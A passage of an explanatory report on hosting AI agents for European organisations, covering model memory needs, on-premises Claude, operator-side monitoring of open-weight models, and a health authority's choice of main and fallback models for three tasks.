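Moonshot charges half as much per token as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, but that price is for Moonshot's own service, which receives the customer's prompts. A European host has its own costs and sets its own price.

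### The organisation's own hardware

Large models need a lot of memory. If a model has $N$ parameters and the server stores each with $b$ bits, the parameters alone take up

$$M = \frac{N \times b}{8} \text{ bytes}$$

Many operators store parameters with fewer bits to save memory, usually with some loss of quality. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

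| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 30.7 billion | 61 GB | 15 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 550 GB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 trillion | 6,000 GB | 1,500 GB |

The G6 servers that AWS (2026) added to its European Sovereign Cloud have up to eight graphics processors with 24 GB each, or 192 GB in total. One processor could hold Gemma 4 at 4 bits. Kimi would need eight full servers, not counting the memory for conversations, and connecting them would make the model slow. A small organisation that wants its own hardware will therefore probably use a much smaller model, which will be much more than three months behind the best closed models. In the power electronics study, a local model repaired most faulty designs but almost never built a new one from a specification.

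Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, weighed the same choice at an American national laboratory. They used closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI for their experiments because these were quick to set up and the data were public. For real work with confidential grid data, they suggest that local models may be preferable, and list offline operation and a stable model version among the advantages. A stable version is useful for an agent because earlier tests still apply if nobody has changed the model or its tools.

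Amazon's AWS AI Factories resemble this option but are closer to an American cloud. AWS installs and operates its own equipment in the customer's data centre, while the customer provides the space and electricity. Since 2 December this equipment can run Claude. It supports Claude Code and the office agent Claude Cowork, and customers can choose among Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable available in a limited number of regions, according to *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026).

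Amazon says that its staff can't read the prompts and that Anthropic has no access to them. This would help against a disclosure order, especially if the customer can check the claim through attestation. But AWS operates the machines and the model is closed, so the customer could lose access to both if the US government orders Amazon to stop providing the service.

### Monitoring without the provider

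When an organisation runs its own model, no outside company stores or reads its prompts, but no outside company monitors for misuse either. If an employee uses the organisation's copy of Kimi to write an attack program, no provider such as Anthropic will notice, and there is no account for a provider to suspend.

Separate classifiers block dangerous requests to closed models, but a customer who downloads another company's open-weight model doesn't get such classifiers with the weights. Any safeguards trained into the model are also easier to remove, since anyone with the file and enough computing power can retrain it. The operator therefore has to control who can send prompts and who can replace the model.

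The organisation also has to review the session logs itself and give someone the authority to stop the agent at night. This may take a few hours a week for an agent with two tools and thirty users. An organisation that gives thousands of employees a general coding agent would need a proper security team.

Even a good team sees only its own organisation's sessions. A European host could compare sessions across its customers, but only by keeping some records, which brings back part of the confidentiality problem. The contract should state what the host checks, how long it keeps the prompts and whom it alerts. On the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Amazon keeps no prompts by default but may retain some for certain models to detect misuse.

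### What European organisations have chosen

The French government chose a domestic model for its staff. On 16 June 2026, four days after the order against Fable, it began to extend several AI tools to all civil servants. To protect sensitive data, it also barred them from using tools like ChatGPT (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*). The government must have planned most of this before the order, since four days is too short to equip a national administration.

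Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, was the first customer for Numspot's work with Mistral. The two companies then extended the offer to other public bodies and regulated companies.

Akbank, a Turkish bank, is interested in running Claude, an American model, on site because local rules restrict where it can keep data. It would use Claude on AWS AI Factories for customer support and risk management. Wheatley writes that Akbank is already using the system, but Amazon lists it only among organisations "looking to bring" Claude into their data centres. Turkey is outside the EU, but a European bank under similar rules would face much the same choice.

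An organisation can move only some of its applications. Airbus is transferring 70 of its roughly 900 applications from AWS to Scaleway under a contract worth more than €50 million, according to Dina. These are ordinary applications, not agents, but an organisation can also move agents selectively because each can have its own host.

These cases are evidence of what buyers worry about, not of how well an agent works on each host. The French examples may also involve assistants that mostly answer questions instead of acting on their own.

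### Three tasks at a health authority

Suppose a regional health authority runs eight hospitals and wants agents for three tasks. One agent would update public web pages about clinics and vaccinations. Another would fix faults in the appointment-booking software, using a test database of invented patients. The third would read doctors' referral letters, check them for missing information and propose a clinic for a clerk to confirm.

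| Task | Worst result of disclosure | Worst result of a cut-off | Host | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | None, since the text is public | Pages are out of date for a few days | American provider's hosted agent | Employees edit the pages |
| Booking software | Attackers learn about weaknesses in the code | Repairs take longer | Own harness, with Claude through Bedrock's European routing | Kimi K3.1 Pro at a European host |
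| Referral letters | Strangers read patients' diagnoses | Patients wait longer for treatment | Own hardware, with a small open-weight model | A Mistral model at a European host |

The web pages don't justify much effort, so the authority buys the most convenient service and gives the agent access only to those pages. The authority doesn't need a second model, because an employee can change the opening hours by hand.

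Choosing a model for the booking software is harder. A strong model helps find faults in a large program, and the code is confidential but contains no patient data. The authority therefore uses Anthropic's model, accepting the exposure to US orders in exchange for better repairs. It runs the harness itself, so it can switch to Kimi by changing the model's address, name and access key. A fallback from another American company would help if Anthropic's service failed, but a broader US order could stop both.

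The referral letters are the most sensitive, but the task is repetitive and a clerk checks every result, so a smaller model may be good enough. If CADA becomes law, the authority will also need to check which assurance level its government has chosen for any cloud service the task uses, including the fallback. If the authority runs the model on its own hardware, a broken server is much more likely to interrupt the work than a foreign order, so the fallback has to run in another building.

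A fallback is useful only if the authority has tried it. Suppose it tests both models on 200 old letters, and the main model proposes the right clinic for 188 while the Mistral model does so for 178. If the hospitals receive 400 letters a day, the clerks would have to correct about 44 proposals instead of 24. At five minutes each, the extra corrections would take 100 minutes a day, which the authority could manage for several weeks.

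The average error rate counts all errors equally, but a letter about a suspected cancer that goes to the wrong clinic matters far more than one about a sore knee. 200 ordinary letters may include only a handful of urgent ones, so the authority should test a separate set of urgent letters. Even if the fallback handles 60 of these without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 5%. The clerk's check has to stay in place whichever model is running.

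The authority also has to arrange the fallback before it needs it. It must sign a data-processing contract with the European host, copy the prompts and tool settings there, and keep recent session records where the second harness can read them. It should also reserve computing capacity, because thousands of organisations could try to rent the same few servers at once if an American model suddenly became unavailable in Europe. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days, according to *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026).

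Twice a year, the authority could process a normal day's letters with the fallback while keeping the main system available. This would reveal an expired access key or a tool that the second model uses incorrectly. The authority should repeat the test whenever either model changes.
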